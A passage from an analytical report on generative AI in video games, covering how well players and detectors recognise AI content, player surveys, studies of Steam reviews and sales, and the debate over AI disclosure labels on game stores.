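Players can also share what they find. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May* (2026), a study of a Reddit forum where people examine suspicious media together, suggests that groups may detect AI-generated media that individuals miss. If each player independently has a 1% chance of noticing a flaw, the chance that at least one notices it is 18% with 20 players and over 99.9% with 1,000. This helps to explain why the known cases of undisclosed AI use mostly involve popular games. A large audience also produces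 more false suspicions, and it doesn't help with AI content that has no visible flaw.

Recognition is also harder during play because players are usually thinking about the game, while participants in a test know that some of the material is AI-generated. In a small study of 21 women, which Ramos includes, participants who were warned that they might be talking to a chatbot correctly identified whether it was a person or a chatbot 85% of the time, compared with 52% without the warning. A store's AI notice may similarly make players look more closely. In their study of Steam reviews, Bazzaz and Cooper found players comparing notices with what they saw in the game.

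Studios also choose which AI output to publish. Bazzaz and Cooper describe earlier research in which readers couldn't tell AI poems from human ones when someone had picked the best AI poems, but did better than chance when the poems were picked at random. A studio can also generate fifty portraits, keep one and have an artist repaint its eyes. The finished portrait is then partly human work, so it can't simply be labelled human or AI. Most of the tests don't include such mixtures.

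People who took the portrait test on a computer scored 3.65 percentage points higher than those who used a phone, possibly because a small screen hides flaws. However, participants chose their own device, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

### The AI content that players miss

Players notice AI-made content mainly when it has obvious errors. Suppose a game has 40 AI-generated pictures, four of them with obvious errors. A player spots those four, and the studio later confirms that AI made them. The player was right all four times and may feel good at recognising AI, but missed the other 36 pictures (90%) and may have enjoyed them as human work. Nothing in the game corrects the player's impression of their own skill.

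In the art test, 37% of the respondents with the lowest opinion of AI art chose an AI-made picture as their favourite and believed that a human had made it. This group scored 63.9% overall, slightly better than people who liked AI art, but when their favourite was AI-made, they recognised it as AI only 20% of the time.

Players blame AI for the failures they notice and credit its successes to human artists, so AI content in games probably has a worse reputation for quality than it would if players knew about all of it. This does not answer ethical objections to AI, which apply equally to images players like, but it means people with those objections cannot reliably avoid AI images by looking.

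### Whether detectors could replace disclosure

If players can't reliably recognise AI content, a store could use software to detect it. Detectors often do better than people. Müller and Choong ran a detector on the same clips their listeners heard, and it was right 94.5% of the time. Li and Stamp (2025), in *Detecting AI-generated Artwork*, trained a program that separated AI art from human art with 97.6% accuracy, though only in baroque, cubist and expressionist styles. General-purpose AI models can now beat young adults at recognising AI portraits, according to *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, but their confidence is a poorer guide to whether they are right. A store would need to rely on that confidence to decide which results to act on.

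Even a detector with few errors would wrongly flag many honest studios, because honest studios may greatly outnumber dishonest ones. Suppose a store tests one voice line from each of 1,000 games without an AI notice, and 100 of these games use AI voices. The table assumes that the detector is wrong equally often on AI and human speech. It also shows the results if a typical listener from the same study judged each line.

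| | AI-voiced games caught, of 100 | Human-voiced games accused, of 900 | Share of accusations that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector | About 95 | About 50 | About one third |
| Human listener | About 71 | About 323 | About four fifths |

Testing more lines makes the problem worse if the store acts on any positive result. With 20 lines per game and independent errors, the detector would wrongly flag at least one line in about 68% of the human-voiced games. In practice the figure would probably be lower, because errors tend to cluster on particular actors or recordings. The store could instead act only when at least half of a game's lines test positive. This would protect most honest studios but miss a game that uses AI voices only for minor characters.

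Detectors also lose accuracy on output from newer AI systems, which stores most need to check. The speech detector's accuracy fell to about 84% on two of the newer types of speech system. *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection* (2026) describes speech from a generator new to the detector as a fundamental problem. A store would have to update its detector constantly as studios adopted new tools, and a studio that wanted to hide its AI use could keep editing a file until it passed.

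Stores can't use a detector to find out how much an artist changed a generated picture or whether anyone proofread a translation. The developer may know both, so detection can't replace developers' statements. When a detector flags a product, a store could ask for sketches or recording sessions before deciding anything, which would give an honest studio a chance to show how it made the work.

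## What players say about AI, and how they treat labelled games

People who can't recognise AI-made art may still object to it, or may not care who made it. Two research firms have surveyed players, and other researchers have analysed players' reviews and estimated how well games with an AI label sell. The results range from broad indifference to overwhelming hostility, partly because the researchers asked different people different questions.

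### Two surveys with opposite results

Quantic Foundry (2025), a company that studies what motivates gamers, found that 85% of its respondents had a negative attitude towards generative AI in video games. About half a year later, GameDiscoverCo surveyed Steam fans and found that only 31% objected to buying games with an AI disclosure, while 43% had no real problem with it (Carless, *What do Steam fans really think about AI in games?*).

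| | Quantic Foundry | GameDiscoverCo |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | October to December 2025 | 25 June to 2 July 2026 |
| Respondents | 1,799 | About 3,800 |
| How the firm reached them | They took a five-minute quiz about their gaming motivations, then chose to answer extra questions | They entered giveaways aimed at committed Steam fans |
| Subject of the question | The use of generative AI in video games | Buying Steam games with any kind of "we used AI" disclosure |
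| Negative answers | 85% | 31% |
| Most negative answer | 63% | 8% |

Gamereactor's *Only 8% of Steam users say they wouldn't buy a game* lists all five answers to GameDiscoverCo's survey question about games that use AI. Of all respondents, 23.4% had absolutely no problem with these games, 19.6% were fine with them, 25.6% were neutral, 23.3% were not "super keen", and 8% would not buy one under any circumstances.

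The difference in subject probably explains much of the gap. Someone who thinks AI is bad for games can still buy a game that contains some, because they like the studio or the price. That person might choose the most negative answer in Quantic Foundry's survey but only "not super keen" in GameDiscoverCo's, where the most negative answer was a promise never to buy.

Neither differences in classification nor differences in age can explain the gap alone. The two firms may have drawn the line between neutral and negative differently, but even if every neutral Steam fan counted as an objector, the total would be 57%, far below 85%. Older respondents to Quantic Foundry's survey were more positive, with 22% of those aged 45 or over having a positive attitude, compared with 3% of those aged 13 to 17. But 22% is only about half of GameDiscoverCo's 43%.

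Opinions do not appear to have softened between the surveys, since Quantic Foundry's own figures became more negative. In 2024, 46% of its respondents were negative about "AI-generated quests/dialogue". In late 2025, when it asked about the two separately, 77% were negative about quests and 83% about dialogue. The change in the question makes the comparison imperfect, but the wording alone is unlikely to explain a rise of more than 30 points.

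The way each firm recruited players is harder to rule out as a cause of the gap. People who enter giveaways want more games and may be less choosy about how studios make them. People who take a quiz about why they play may think about games as a craft. Neither firm drew a random sample, so neither figure is a reliable estimate for all players. Asking the same people both questions would be the best way to explain the gap.

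GameDiscoverCo's result is more useful for predicting purchases because its survey question was about buying. But people don't always act on their survey answers. Players who say they are "fine" with AI may still leave when they see an ugly AI-generated banner, and others may buy a game they had sworn to avoid because they didn't read the AI notice.

### Which uses players accept

Players in both surveys distinguished between uses of AI. Quantic Foundry's respondents were most hostile to AI in artwork, music, sound effects, stories and dialogue. They were more open to AI that adjusts a game's difficulty to the player, though half were negative about that too.

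GameDiscoverCo also let people describe in their own words which uses of AI they accept. Carless analysed 2,100 of the answers, partly with the AI model Claude, and found that about 51% accepted AI for some purposes but not others. The acceptable use people mentioned most often was help with programming (about 239 mentions), followed by prototypes and placeholder assets (119) and tedious or repetitive tasks (101). Since respondents listed whatever came to mind, someone who didn't mention programming did not necessarily object to it.

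Yet 56% of the Steam fans wanted developers to disclose AI coding helpers, and only 8% did not. Their tolerance of AI-written code is compatible with wanting to know when it is used. Many would therefore like a broader rule than Valve's, which no longer requires studios to report such tools. This helps explain the dispute over *Big Walk*, whose developers had modified a few lines of chatbot code.

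Attitudes also vary between groups of players. In Quantic Foundry's survey, women and non-binary players were about 25% to 30% more likely than men to choose the most negative answer. Players who care about stories or customisation were slightly more negative than others, and those who enjoy making a character more powerful were slightly more positive. These links with players' preferences are real but weak. The strongest, for enjoying making a character more powerful, was a correlation of 0.15, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. It accounts for only about 2% of the variation in attitudes, too little for a studio to predict what a particular customer thinks.

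Only 17% of the Steam fans surveyed by GameDiscoverCo believed that developers disclose all their use of AI in pictures and sound, while the largest group, 35%, believed that only "some" developers do. About 44% said they read the notices in detail, 45% said they glance at them and 11% said they ignore them. Ordinary customers probably read the notices less carefully than these figures suggest, because the respondents were unusually committed fans and people tend to overstate how carefully they read.

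### What half a million reviews show

Reviews come from people who have at least tried a game, so they avoid some of the problems with asking people about hypothetical purchases. Bazzaz and Cooper collected 508,192 English-language Steam reviews. About a third were for 5,970 games with an AI label, and the rest were for 5,186 games that players had tagged as using rule-based procedural generation.

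The share of reviews that give a thumbs-up was 68.4% for games with an AI label and 86.3% for procedural games. Bazzaz and Cooper also used DistilBERT, a language model, to classify the text of each review as positive or negative. It classified 53% of the reviews of AI-labelled games as positive, compared with 69% for procedural games.

Only 49.5% of reviewers who mentioned AI recommended the game, but they wrote just 4.7% of the reviews of AI-labelled games. Among the other reviews, the recommendation rate was still only about 69.3%. Nearly all of the gap between AI-labelled and procedural games therefore comes from reviewers who didn't mention AI. Some of them may have disliked AI-made content without recognising it, or disliked AI without saying so. Others may have been playing worse games.

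The gap also depends heavily on the type of game and how long people played:

- In action games, procedural titles had a recommendation rate 27.5 percentage points higher than AI-labelled ones. In simulations the difference was only 1.6 points.
- Among games in early access, which studios sell before they are finished, the gap was 8 points. Among full releases it was 21.1 points. Some reviewers assumed that the AI art in unfinished games was temporary.
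- Leaving out reviews by people who had played for less than two hours, the usual limit for a Steam refund, raised the rate for AI-labelled games by 10.4 points but the rate for procedural games by only 4.3.

People who dislike an AI-labelled game tend to give up on it early. This could be because ugly AI art puts them off in the first few minutes, or because many of these games are short, cheap or broken. Reviewers of AI-labelled games had played for a median of about two and a half hours, compared with six hours for procedural games.

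### Paid and free games

The biggest difference is between paid and free games. Paid games with an AI label did fairly well, at 78.9%, while free ones did badly, at 50.1%. For procedural games the rates were close, at 86.9% for paid and 83.1% for free.

Bazzaz and Cooper used a statistical model to account for price, early access and playtime together. They estimated an odds ratio of 0.63 for AI-labelled games, and a further ratio of 0.36 for those that are free. An odds ratio of 0.63 means that an AI-labelled game gets 63% as many thumbs-up per thumbs-down as a comparable procedural game.

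The study does not state whether the 0.63 describes paid or free games, but the raw rates show that it must describe paid games. The odds for paid games are 78.9/21.1, or 3.74, with an AI label and 86.9/13.1, or 6.63, for procedural games, which gives a ratio of 0.56. The same calculation for free games gives 0.20, which is about 0.36 times 0.56. The ratio for free games therefore comes from multiplying the main ratio, 0.63, by the extra one. If free games had been the starting point, the main ratio would have been close to 0.2 and the extra one well above 1.

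The two ratios can then be turned back into percentages:

1. For paid games, the procedural odds of 6.63 times 0.63 are 4.18. That is 4.18 thumbs-up for each thumbs-down, or 4.18 out of 5.18, which is about 81%.
2. For free games, the procedural odds are 83.1/16.9, or 4.92. Multiplying by 0.63 and then by 0.36 gives about 1.12, which is about 53%.

| | Procedural games | AI-labelled games, calculated from the model | AI-labelled games, observed |
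|---|---|---|---|
| Paid | 86.9% | About 81% | 78.9% |
| Free | 83.1% | About 53% | 50.1% |

The calculated figures are approximate because they apply adjusted ratios to unadjusted rates. They are only two or three points above the observed figures, so early access and playtime explain little of the gap. Adjusting for playtime may even be a mistake, because if AI art makes people quit early, the adjustment removes some of the harm the researchers wanted to measure.

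Free games also distort the comparison between AI-labelled and procedural games. The published rates imply that free games received roughly 36% of the reviews in the AI-labelled group and about 16% in the procedural group. If the AI-labelled group had the same mix of reviews for free and paid games as the procedural group, its rate would be about 74% and the gap would shrink from 18 points to 12.

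The low rate for free games may come from a small number of very popular ones. In Steam's "Free To Play" genre, AI-labelled games did slightly better than procedural ones (74.5% against 73.1%), so the deficit must come from free games listed under other genres, perhaps a few large action games with many negative reviews. When Bazzaz and Cooper gave equal weight to each game with at least ten reviews, procedural games were still ahead, so a few popular games can't explain the whole difference. They did not report that check separately for free games.

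### Why procedural games are a poor baseline

Games tagged "Procedural Generation" are an unusually well-liked group, so comparing AI-labelled games with them does not show how AI affects a game's reception. A game gets the tag only if it has an audience that noticed the feature and cared enough to vote for the tag. A game that nobody plays can have an AI label but is unlikely to get this tag.

Procedural generation is also often a game's main attraction. Fans of roguelikes, in which each attempt takes place in a newly arranged dungeon, buy them for the variety, while few people buy a game for AI-generated menu icons. The procedural games also cost more on average ($14.70 against $10.23 for paid games), and many came out years before the AI label existed, so their developers had more time to fix problems.

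Bazzaz and Cooper acknowledge that the two technologies are not equivalent and say their study compares how players receive them. A better baseline for the effect of AI would be unlabelled games of the same genre, price, age and budget. Digital Citizen's *Steam Games That Disclose AI Use May Sell Far Less*, an analysis of paid games from 2025, comes closer. Among games with at least 100 reviews, it reports an average rating of 84.6% for those with an AI label and 88.3% for those without. This 3.7-point gap is much smaller than the 17.9-point gap in the procedural comparison, but the analysis leaves out free games and the many games with few reviews.

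### Five themes in players' complaints and praise

To learn why players respond as they do, Bazzaz and Cooper's team read 600 reviews that mentioned AI, taking the most upvoted one for each game. They made 70% of the sample negative because negative reviews tend to contain more detail. The themes therefore show the range of opinions but not how common each is.

Many reviewers treated bad AI art as evidence that the developer hadn't cared. This suspicion could lead players to doubt other parts of the game, even those made by people. Some also objected to the price, and one complained about being charged $126 for AI content and stock photographs.

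Some reviewers objected to AI on principle and gave a thumbs-down to games they had enjoyed. One called a game nearly perfect but refused to recommend it because of AI artwork in the scenery. Others preferred crude human drawings to polished AI ones. The researchers often struggled to separate these objections from complaints about quality, since a reviewer who writes only "AI slop" could mean either.

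Players liked AI when it did something new or had a limited role. They praised characters who could hold a conversation, and one player approved of a developer who had used AI to sharpen existing artwork. A reviewer of one storytelling game was delighted by an AI king who mocked players for dull stories.

Some reviewers distrusted what developers said about their use of AI. One rejected a developer's statement that AI pictures had served only as references, because hands in the game had three fingers or more than five. Another used archived web pages to dispute a developer's claim that it had always been open about AI.

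A few players complained that a game should have used AI, mainly for translations and voices. One thought AI could have fixed a game's bad translation within two hours.

A hypothetical card game, *Ferryman's Hand*, could attract all five responses. Players might resent its AI-drawn cards, enjoy talking to its AI ferryman and criticise the studio for a vague notice about AI use. Its unchecked AI translation into German might also anger people who would have welcomed a good one.

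Bazzaz and Cooper suggest that the sentiment of review text differs from recommendations partly because some reviewers praise a game but don't recommend it. This is doubtful because if such protest votes were the main cause, positive text would be more common than recommendations, but it was less common in every group. Among reviewers who mentioned AI, for example, DistilBERT classified 36.3% of the reviews as positive, while 49.5% recommended the game. Protest votes exist, but DistilBERT may also tend to classify game reviews as more negative than their writers intended.

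### Two studies with the same weak comparison group

*Association between Player Perception and AI Disclosure on Steam* (Wiesinger, Pirker and Helic, 2026) compared AI-labelled games with unlabelled games from the same popular Steam categories. AI-related words appeared in negative reviews at a rate of 22.3% for labelled games and 17.2% for unlabelled ones.

The difference of about five points could easily be due to chance. Its 95% confidence interval runs from −3.0 to 12.9, so the rate for labelled games could be anywhere from slightly lower to much higher. The interval is wide mainly because only 19 unlabelled games had enough negative reviews to include, compared with 70 labelled ones. The difference shrinks to about two points when the minimum number of negative reviews per game is raised from 30 to 50. Wiesinger and colleagues accept that the difference is not statistically significant,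 but their abstract describes more AI-related criticism of labelled games without that qualification.

The word list is also a problem because, besides "AI" and "ChatGPT", it includes "lazy", "sloppy" and "soulless", which players used about games long before image generators existed. This may explain why the rate was as high as 17.2% for games without a label. Some reviewers of those games may also have suspected undisclosed AI. Even a clear difference between labelled and unlabelled games would have been unsurprising, because a label gives unhappy players one more thing to mention.

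Madanamootoo and Alla reused lists of games from the same project to compare ratings. The median share of positive reviews was 85.9% for 86 labelled games and 97.8% for 54 unlabelled ones. They call the gap "not interpretable" because the unlabelled games were exceptionally well reviewed. All 54 had at least 80% positive reviews, which is not true of Steam games in general.

This also weakens Wiesinger and colleagues' comparison. If the unlabelled games on the project's list were unusually well liked, the 19 that still had 30 negative reviews may be untypical both of that list and of games in general. Their reviewers may complain about different things from people who dislike an average game.

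Madanamootoo and Alla conclude that players receive labelled games about as well as they receive the rest of Steam's catalogue. Their 85.9% is close to the 84.6% in the analysis of paid games from 2025, so it is believable for labelled games that attract some attention. But their data contain no representative group of unlabelled games, so they can't show that their figure is typical of the catalogue. They also declare a commercial interest in the answer. Madanamootoo co-founded a company that offers AI planning tools to game developers, and Alla co-founded an AI company.

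### Whether labelled games sell less

Steam doesn't publish sales figures, so researchers estimate them from the number of reviews. In *Three years of AI on Steam*, Sulka Haro, who heads the game studio Mainframe Industries and writes as fragwyz, examined all 53,597 games released on Steam between July 2023 and July 2026. Haro estimated each game's revenue by assuming 30 copies sold per review and multiplying by the list price. A $5 game with two reviews would be estimated to have sold 60 copies and earned $300.

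Haro's estimate for the median game with any reviews is the same, and 28% of games have none. The top 1% of games take about 94% of the estimated revenue. The estimates ignore discounts, lower prices in some countries and Steam's 30% share, so they are too rough to show what any one game earned. They are more useful for comparing groups, as long as buyers of labelled and unlabelled games are equally likely to write reviews. If people who object to AI post more reviews in protest, Haro's method would overstate the sales of labelled games.

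Labelled games reached 100 reviews, or about 3,000 sales, at 55% of the rate of unlabelled games released in the same month. GamesRadar+ concluded from the census that games with AI are just as likely to fail as games without it, which is roughly true of failure but misleading about success. If, for example, 10 of every 100 unlabelled games reached 100 reviews, only 5.5 of every 100 labelled games would, but the failure rates would still look similar, at 90% for unlabelled games and 94.5% for labelled ones.

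The ratio has not improved in two years. Labelled games' share of estimated sales rose from 3–6% in 2024 to 10–27% in late 2025 and 2026, but Haro attributes this to the growing number of such games and a few hits. In most quarters, two games brought in 45–79% of the revenue from labelled games.

Haro also compared the notices of 138 successful labelled games (at least 1,000 reviews) with those of 400 unsuccessful ones (fewer than 50). The unsuccessful games were more likely to mention AI pictures (72% against 57%). The successful ones were three times as likely to mention AI voices and localization, and their notices were longer, with a median of 22 words against 13. AI voices probably don't explain their success, because a studio that can afford a large script and several languages has more uses for AI voices and localization, and a careless notice could do it more harm.

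Burton (2025), in *AI in Games*, tried to account for such differences between studios. Burton, who works for the data company Game Oracle, counted the first-month reviews of 9,879 paid games released between January and October 2025. Labelled games averaged four reviews and unlabelled games seven, according to Digital Citizen. Burton then diagrammed the factors that might affect both a studio's use of AI and its sales, and adjusted for factors such as the publisher, the developer's experience and the type of game. After these adjustments, labelled games had about 53% fewer reviews than unlabelled ones.

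This is close to what Haro's census suggests. The gap did not shrink when Burton compared similar developers, and the penalty was largest for established studios. Burton found that AI made no difference for weak games, perhaps because they would have sold almost nothing anyway.

Burton's result could still reflect something the analysis didn't measure. PC Gamer's *Data analyst finds 'AI stigma' on Steam* quotes Burton's estimate that such a factor would have to raise the odds of using AI 2.7 times and also cut reviews by 22%. Burton presents this condition as hard to meet, but a small budget might meet it. Of two equally experienced developers without a publisher, the one who can't pay an artist is much more likely to use an image generator, and probably also has less money for advertising and testing.

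### Separating AI, the label and being found out

Tim Sweeney of Epic Games blames the label for lost sales. The sales estimates are consistent with that, but they would look the same if buyers ignored the label and found labelled games less appealing. At least four situations can lower a game's ratings or sales, and existing data don't distinguish between them.

| Situation | What could put players off |
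|---|---|
| The game contains AI content, and players don't know | Only the quality of the content |
| The developer discloses the AI content | The quality, and the knowledge that AI made it |
| Someone else exposes the AI content | The quality, the knowledge, and the feeling that the developer hid it |
| The game contains no AI content, but players suspect it | Only the suspicion |

According to VICE's *Steam Reviews Have a Serious AI Problem That Needs to Be Fixed*, the role-playing game *Shrine's Legacy* received negative reviews accusing it of using AI after its launch in October 2025, and its developer says the accusations are false. In the experiment with *Super Mario Bros.* and *Sokoban* levels, players gave lower ratings to levels they believed AI had made, which is consistent with mistaken suspicion of AI use lowering a game's ratings.

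The best evidence on disclosure comes from outside games. In *The transparency dilemma* (2025), Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann report thirteen experiments on trust, with scenarios involving supervisors, professors, analysts and creative professionals. According to Bazzaz and Cooper's summary, people trusted someone less if that person disclosed using AI for a task than if they didn't disclose it. Trust fell further when a third party revealed the AI use.

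If the same applies to game studios, a studio loses some trust by disclosing its AI use, but loses more if it hides that use and is exposed. Suppose disclosure lowers trust by 10 points on some scale and exposure lowers it by 25. A studio that cared only about trust would then do better on average by hiding its AI use if the chance of exposure were below 10/25, or 40%. The chance may be well below that for a small game whose AI-made content has no obvious flaws, and much higher for a famous game with thousands of players looking for errors.

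These numbers are invented, and the experiments may not carry over to games. Trusting a professor who marks essays with AI is different from buying a $10 card game with AI art. Players may care less about the developer's honesty if the game is fun, or more if they see AI as a threat to artists. Bazzaz and Cooper liken a vague notice to exposure by a third party, because players punish a developer who admits that AI made the music but leaves out that it also made the pictures. The reviews they quote make this plausible, but they did not measure how much trust such developers lost.

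### How to measure the effect of the label

Researchers could use existing data to study the label's effect on sales by looking at games whose developers added it after release. Using archived store pages, Haro found that developers had added the label after launch to 22% of labelled games with significant revenue, in many cases around the time Valve rewrote its rule in January 2026. The game may not have changed when the label appeared, so a sudden fall in sales would be evidence that the label deters buyers.

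To estimate how a label affects sales, a researcher would need to compare labelled games with similar unlabelled ones, because sales of most games decline over time. Suppose a game sells 1,000 copies in the month before it adds a label and 800 in the month after, while similar unlabelled games fall from 1,000 to 900. The label would then account for about 100 of the 200 lost sales. The researcher would have to exclude games such as *Crimson Desert*, whose studio added its notice during a public controversy, because the controversy could also have affected sales.

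Madanamootoo and Alla's figures weakly suggest that an AI label does not sharply lower a game's ratings. In their sample, games from before 2024 that added a label later had a median of 84.6% positive reviews, compared with 85.9% for newer labelled games. Many of the older games' reviews must date from before the label, so if the label alone sharply lowered ratings, the newer games should have done noticeably worse. But the two groups differ in age and popularity, and a label could reduce sales without changing the opinions of those who still buy.

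A randomised experiment would give a clearer answer. Researchers could build a small online store and give each participant $20 to spend on real games or keep. One of the games would be *Ferryman's Hand*, in two versions that differ only in whether an illustrator or an image generator made the cards. Both versions would include the AI translations, so a general notice about AI content would be true of either. The researchers would randomise which version each participant was offered and whether its page showed the notice.

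The researchers could isolate the effect of the label by comparing people who saw the notice with people who didn't, for the same version, and the effect of the AI art by comparing the two versions without the notice. To test the effect of finding out later, they could let buyers who had seen no notice play for an hour, then tell some of them about the AI content, half through the developer and half through a news article. They could then compare ratings and refund requests.

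The experiment would need a large sample because most people who see a game's page don't buy it. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in purchases from 10% to 8%, researchers would need about 3,200 people who saw the notice and another 3,200 who didn't. They would also have to tell all participants about the AI content at the end and offer refunds, since some would have bought the game without information they cared about.

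Valve could run a larger test on Steam without hiding the notice from anyone. It could place the notice near the top of the page for half of a game's visitors and leave it further down for the rest, then compare how many in each group bought the game, asked for a refund or recommended it.

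## Whether stores should label AI use, and how

Knowing exactly how much an AI label reduces sales would not settle whether stores should require one. Tim Sweeney, the head of Epic Games, thinks they should not. Many developers disagree, including some from the small studios he wants to protect. The answer depends much on the label's design, because some objections to a single yes-or-no notice don't apply to a more detailed one.

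### Sweeney's case against labels

In November 2025 Matt Workman, a cinematographer and motion-capture specialist, called on all digital stores to drop the "Made with AI" label. Epic Games boss Tim Sweeney agreed, predicting that AI would be part of "nearly all future production", according to VGC's *Epic’s Tim Sweeney says it ‘makes no sense’ for game stores*. PC Gamer's *It's not weird to want a generative AI disclosure on games* reports that he also compared Steam's rule to making everyone disclose their haircare routine. He later accused Valve of taking opportunities from small developers and "facilitating" review bombing, the mass posting of negative reviews to punish a game, according to GamesRadar+'s *Epic Games boss Tim Sweeney doubles down on his critique*.

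He added an economic argument in June 2026, in PC Gamer's *Tim Sweeney on the future of games* (2026). There he called the label a "Scarlet Letter" and Valve's policy "really irresponsible". His case rests on three premises:

1. Nearly all games will use AI, so a label will not distinguish them.
2. The label attracts hostility that has nothing to do with a game's quality.
3. Stores should not impose that cost on developers, least of all on small ones that need AI to compete.

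Sweeney has a commercial interest in whether stores label AI use. HotHardware's *Epic Games CEO Tim Sweeney Blasts Valve AI Content Rules As Irresponsible* points out that he wants developers and customers to accept AI more readily as Epic builds it into Unreal Engine 6, the next version of its game engine. Epic's store also competes with Steam. This is a good reason to test his premises, but it doesn't make them wrong.

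### Will nearly all games use AI?

Most developers still report that they don't use generative AI. In November 2026, the organisers of the Game Developers Conference put the share who do at 40%, slightly more than the 36% in their previous survey (Lane, *40% of game developers use generative AI according to a new report*, 2026). But the research firm Omdia and the Game Developer Collective found that the share fell from 36% in early 2025 to 29% in early 2026 (Outlook Respawn, *AI in video games*, 2026).

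But these figures are shares of individual developers, and teams make most large games. If 40% of developers used AI and were spread randomly across studios, a team of ten would include at least one user 99% of the time. AI users are actually concentrated in certain studios, because some studios ban the tools. Even so, Sweeney's prediction may already be close to true for large games if one programmer using a chatbot counts as AI use.

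Workman mainly objected to that broad definition. He wrote that Steam's label would apply to anyone who used Unreal Engine, Gmail or Slack, according to GamesRadar+'s *Valve artist says that's "like saying food products shouldn't have their ingredients* (2025). Valve largely addressed this objection two months later, when it limited the rule to AI content that players encounter. About half of new games have a label under the narrower rule, so the label still distinguishes some games from others.

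A yes-or-no label may not stay informative for long, because it will tell buyers almost nothing if nearly every game carries it. GamesRadar+'s *Half of all games released on Steam will use AI by 2028* reported that forecast in July 2026, and by November 53% of new releases already carried the label. Buyers could still want to know whether AI made the voices or only the menu icons, just as shoppers who know that most packaged food contains salt may want to know how much. Sweeney's first premise is therefore a good objection to yes-or-no labels, and to any rule that covers every use of AI, but not to labels in general.

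### Is the hostility unrelated to quality?

PC Gamer's interviewer gave Sweeney an example that supports his premise. Viewers of a Microsoft showcase were excited about a new *Crazy Taxi* game, but the mood reversed within about ten minutes, once people noticed its AI disclosure. They can't have been reacting to how the game plays. Sales estimates also fit his premise, although they can't separate the label's effect from that of the AI content. Windows Central cites an estimate that established studios with a good record sell 40% to 60% less when they use AI.

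However, some players may treat the label as a rough guide to quality. According to GamesRadar+, AI-labelled games account for 60% to 90% of the growth in Steam's monthly releases, and almost none of them make money. A player who has tried several poor ones has reason to be wary of the next. This is unfair to good games with the label, and among paid games with a reasonable number of reviews, the difference in ratings between labelled and unlabelled games is small. Developers have similar doubts. In the Omdia survey, 47% thought generative AI could harm the quality of games and 11% thought it could improve it.

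Other players object on ethical grounds, and Sweeney partly agrees with them. He told PC Gamer that many AI companies had behaved badly early on, and that AI tools would deserve praise if some companies hadn't been "ripping off people's content". He expects properly licensed training data to solve the problem. Until it does, a player can reasonably refuse to buy an excellent game because it contains AI art.

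AI use can also draw hostility without a label. The interviewer reminded Sweeney that Larian, the studio behind *Baldur's Gate 3*, had to back down after describing how it used AI for tedious work and early concepts. Steam doesn't require a notice for concepts that stay inside the studio. Players criticised the AI paintings in *Crimson Desert* before the game had a notice. If stores dropped their labels, some of the anger would probably come later, from people who had already paid.

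### Should stores impose the cost?

Sweeney argues that small studios can't compete without AI. Epic has spent billions of dollars on *Fortnite* over nine years, and a new company with 100 employees has to win over players who can play *Fortnite* for free. He thinks the number of players will no longer grow much, so studios have to make better games for the same audience at lower cost. They also need Steam, where players can add upcoming games to a wishlist. In his view, this forces them to choose between a damaging label and falling behind rivals that use better tools.

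The choice is less stark than he suggests. His main example is a coding assistant that spends an hour finding a bug, which a programmer then fixes in five minutes. Valve had stopped requiring a notice for this kind of use five months before the interview. He also described artists using AI pictures as inspiration, which needs no notice if the pictures stay in the studio. A city that a developer generates with AI and players then explore is the clearest case for a label among his examples.

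A small studio that pays an illustrator has higher costs than a competitor that uses an image generator, and without a label customers may not know the difference. This may be one reason some small developers support Valve's disclosure rule. Brian "Burgee", who makes the role-playing game *Erenshor*, says in GamesRadar+'s *Steam’s required AI disclosure is the right move* that players have a right to know how studios make their games and to choose what they support. Brandon Sheffield, who directs games at Necrosoft, wishes every platform had the same rule. Helen Carmichael of Grey Alien Games also favours transparency, but she notes that casual games already use generative AI widely, which suggests that not every audience minds.

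Valve gave a different reason for the rule in 2024. According to TweakTown's *Valve will now allow games with AI-generated content to be released*, the company said it now better understood "the landscape and risks" and could be "much more open to releasing games using AI". Disclosure was thus part of the arrangement that let many of these games onto Steam. Stuff adds that disclosure would help Valve quickly withdraw games affected by copyright claims.

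But these reasons justify disclosure only to the store. Valve could collect the answers without publishing them, so the case for publishing has to rest on what buyers gain. In October 2026 Valve described its role as promoting good games, not stigmatising bad ones, according to PC Format's *Valve reaguje na wylew śmieciowych gier na Steamie* (2026). If Sweeney is right about the label's effect, publishing the answers stigmatises some games anyway.

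### What buyers gain, and who pays for honesty

Ayi Sánchez, an artist at Valve who has worked on *Counter-Strike*, compared Workman's proposal to removing the ingredients list from food. He argued that consumers should be able to use what a product contains to decide whether to buy it. Workman replied that food can harm people's health and art can't. That is true, but shoppers also use labels for reasons other than health. Some want to know whether eggs came from caged hens, even if they can't taste the difference.

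Sweeney's joke about haircare raises a fair question about where such demands should end. A sensible rule would require disclosure only of facts that are about the product and that many buyers want to know. That would cover AI art but not a developer's shampoo, which meets neither condition. AI-written code is a harder case, because players never see it, but more than half of the Steam fans in this summer's player survey wanted a notice for AI coding tools.

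Sánchez also accused AI of "cultural laundering" and infringing artists' rights. Steam's notice is poorly suited to people who share this objection, because Valve doesn't require developers to name their tools. A picture from a generator trained on licensed images gets the same notice as one from a generator trained on images taken without permission. Sweeney praised Adobe for documenting where its training data came from, but PC Gamer points out that Epic's own artists use Google's Nano Banana and OpenAI's GPT Image, neither of which is advertised as controlling its training data so strictly. Studios could add the tool's name to the notice with almost no effort, and buyers could then look up how its maker trained it.

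The best argument for labels is that buyers can't tell for themselves whether a game was made with AI. Players are poor at recognising AI content, and only the developer knows how the game was made. This also makes it easy for developers to get away with a false answer. Sheffield supports Steam's rule "even if many devs simply don't disclose it", and Workman called the rule unenforced. A developer who discloses AI use faces hostility for it, while a competitor who hides it avoids that hostility and may look more principled.

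Checks could reduce this unfairness, but they would have to be frequent. Suppose a label would cut a game's sales by 15%, and a store removes games at launch if it catches their developers lying. A developer who cares only about money would do better by lying unless the chance of getting caught were above 15%. If Valve had asked for sketches and project files from 5% of November's unlabelled releases, it would have had to check about 123 games and still fallen well short of 15%. It could make up the difference with a harsher penalty, such as closing the developer's account, but that would also punish honest mistakes more severely.

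### A survey of people who work in games

In March 2026 the trade publication GamesIndustry.biz surveyed 826 people in the industry about AI over just under two weeks. PC Gamer reports that 88.4% thought Valve should force developers to declare any use of generative AI. About 65% of respondents worked at studios with fewer than 50 people, and 78.1% said they never used AI for anything.

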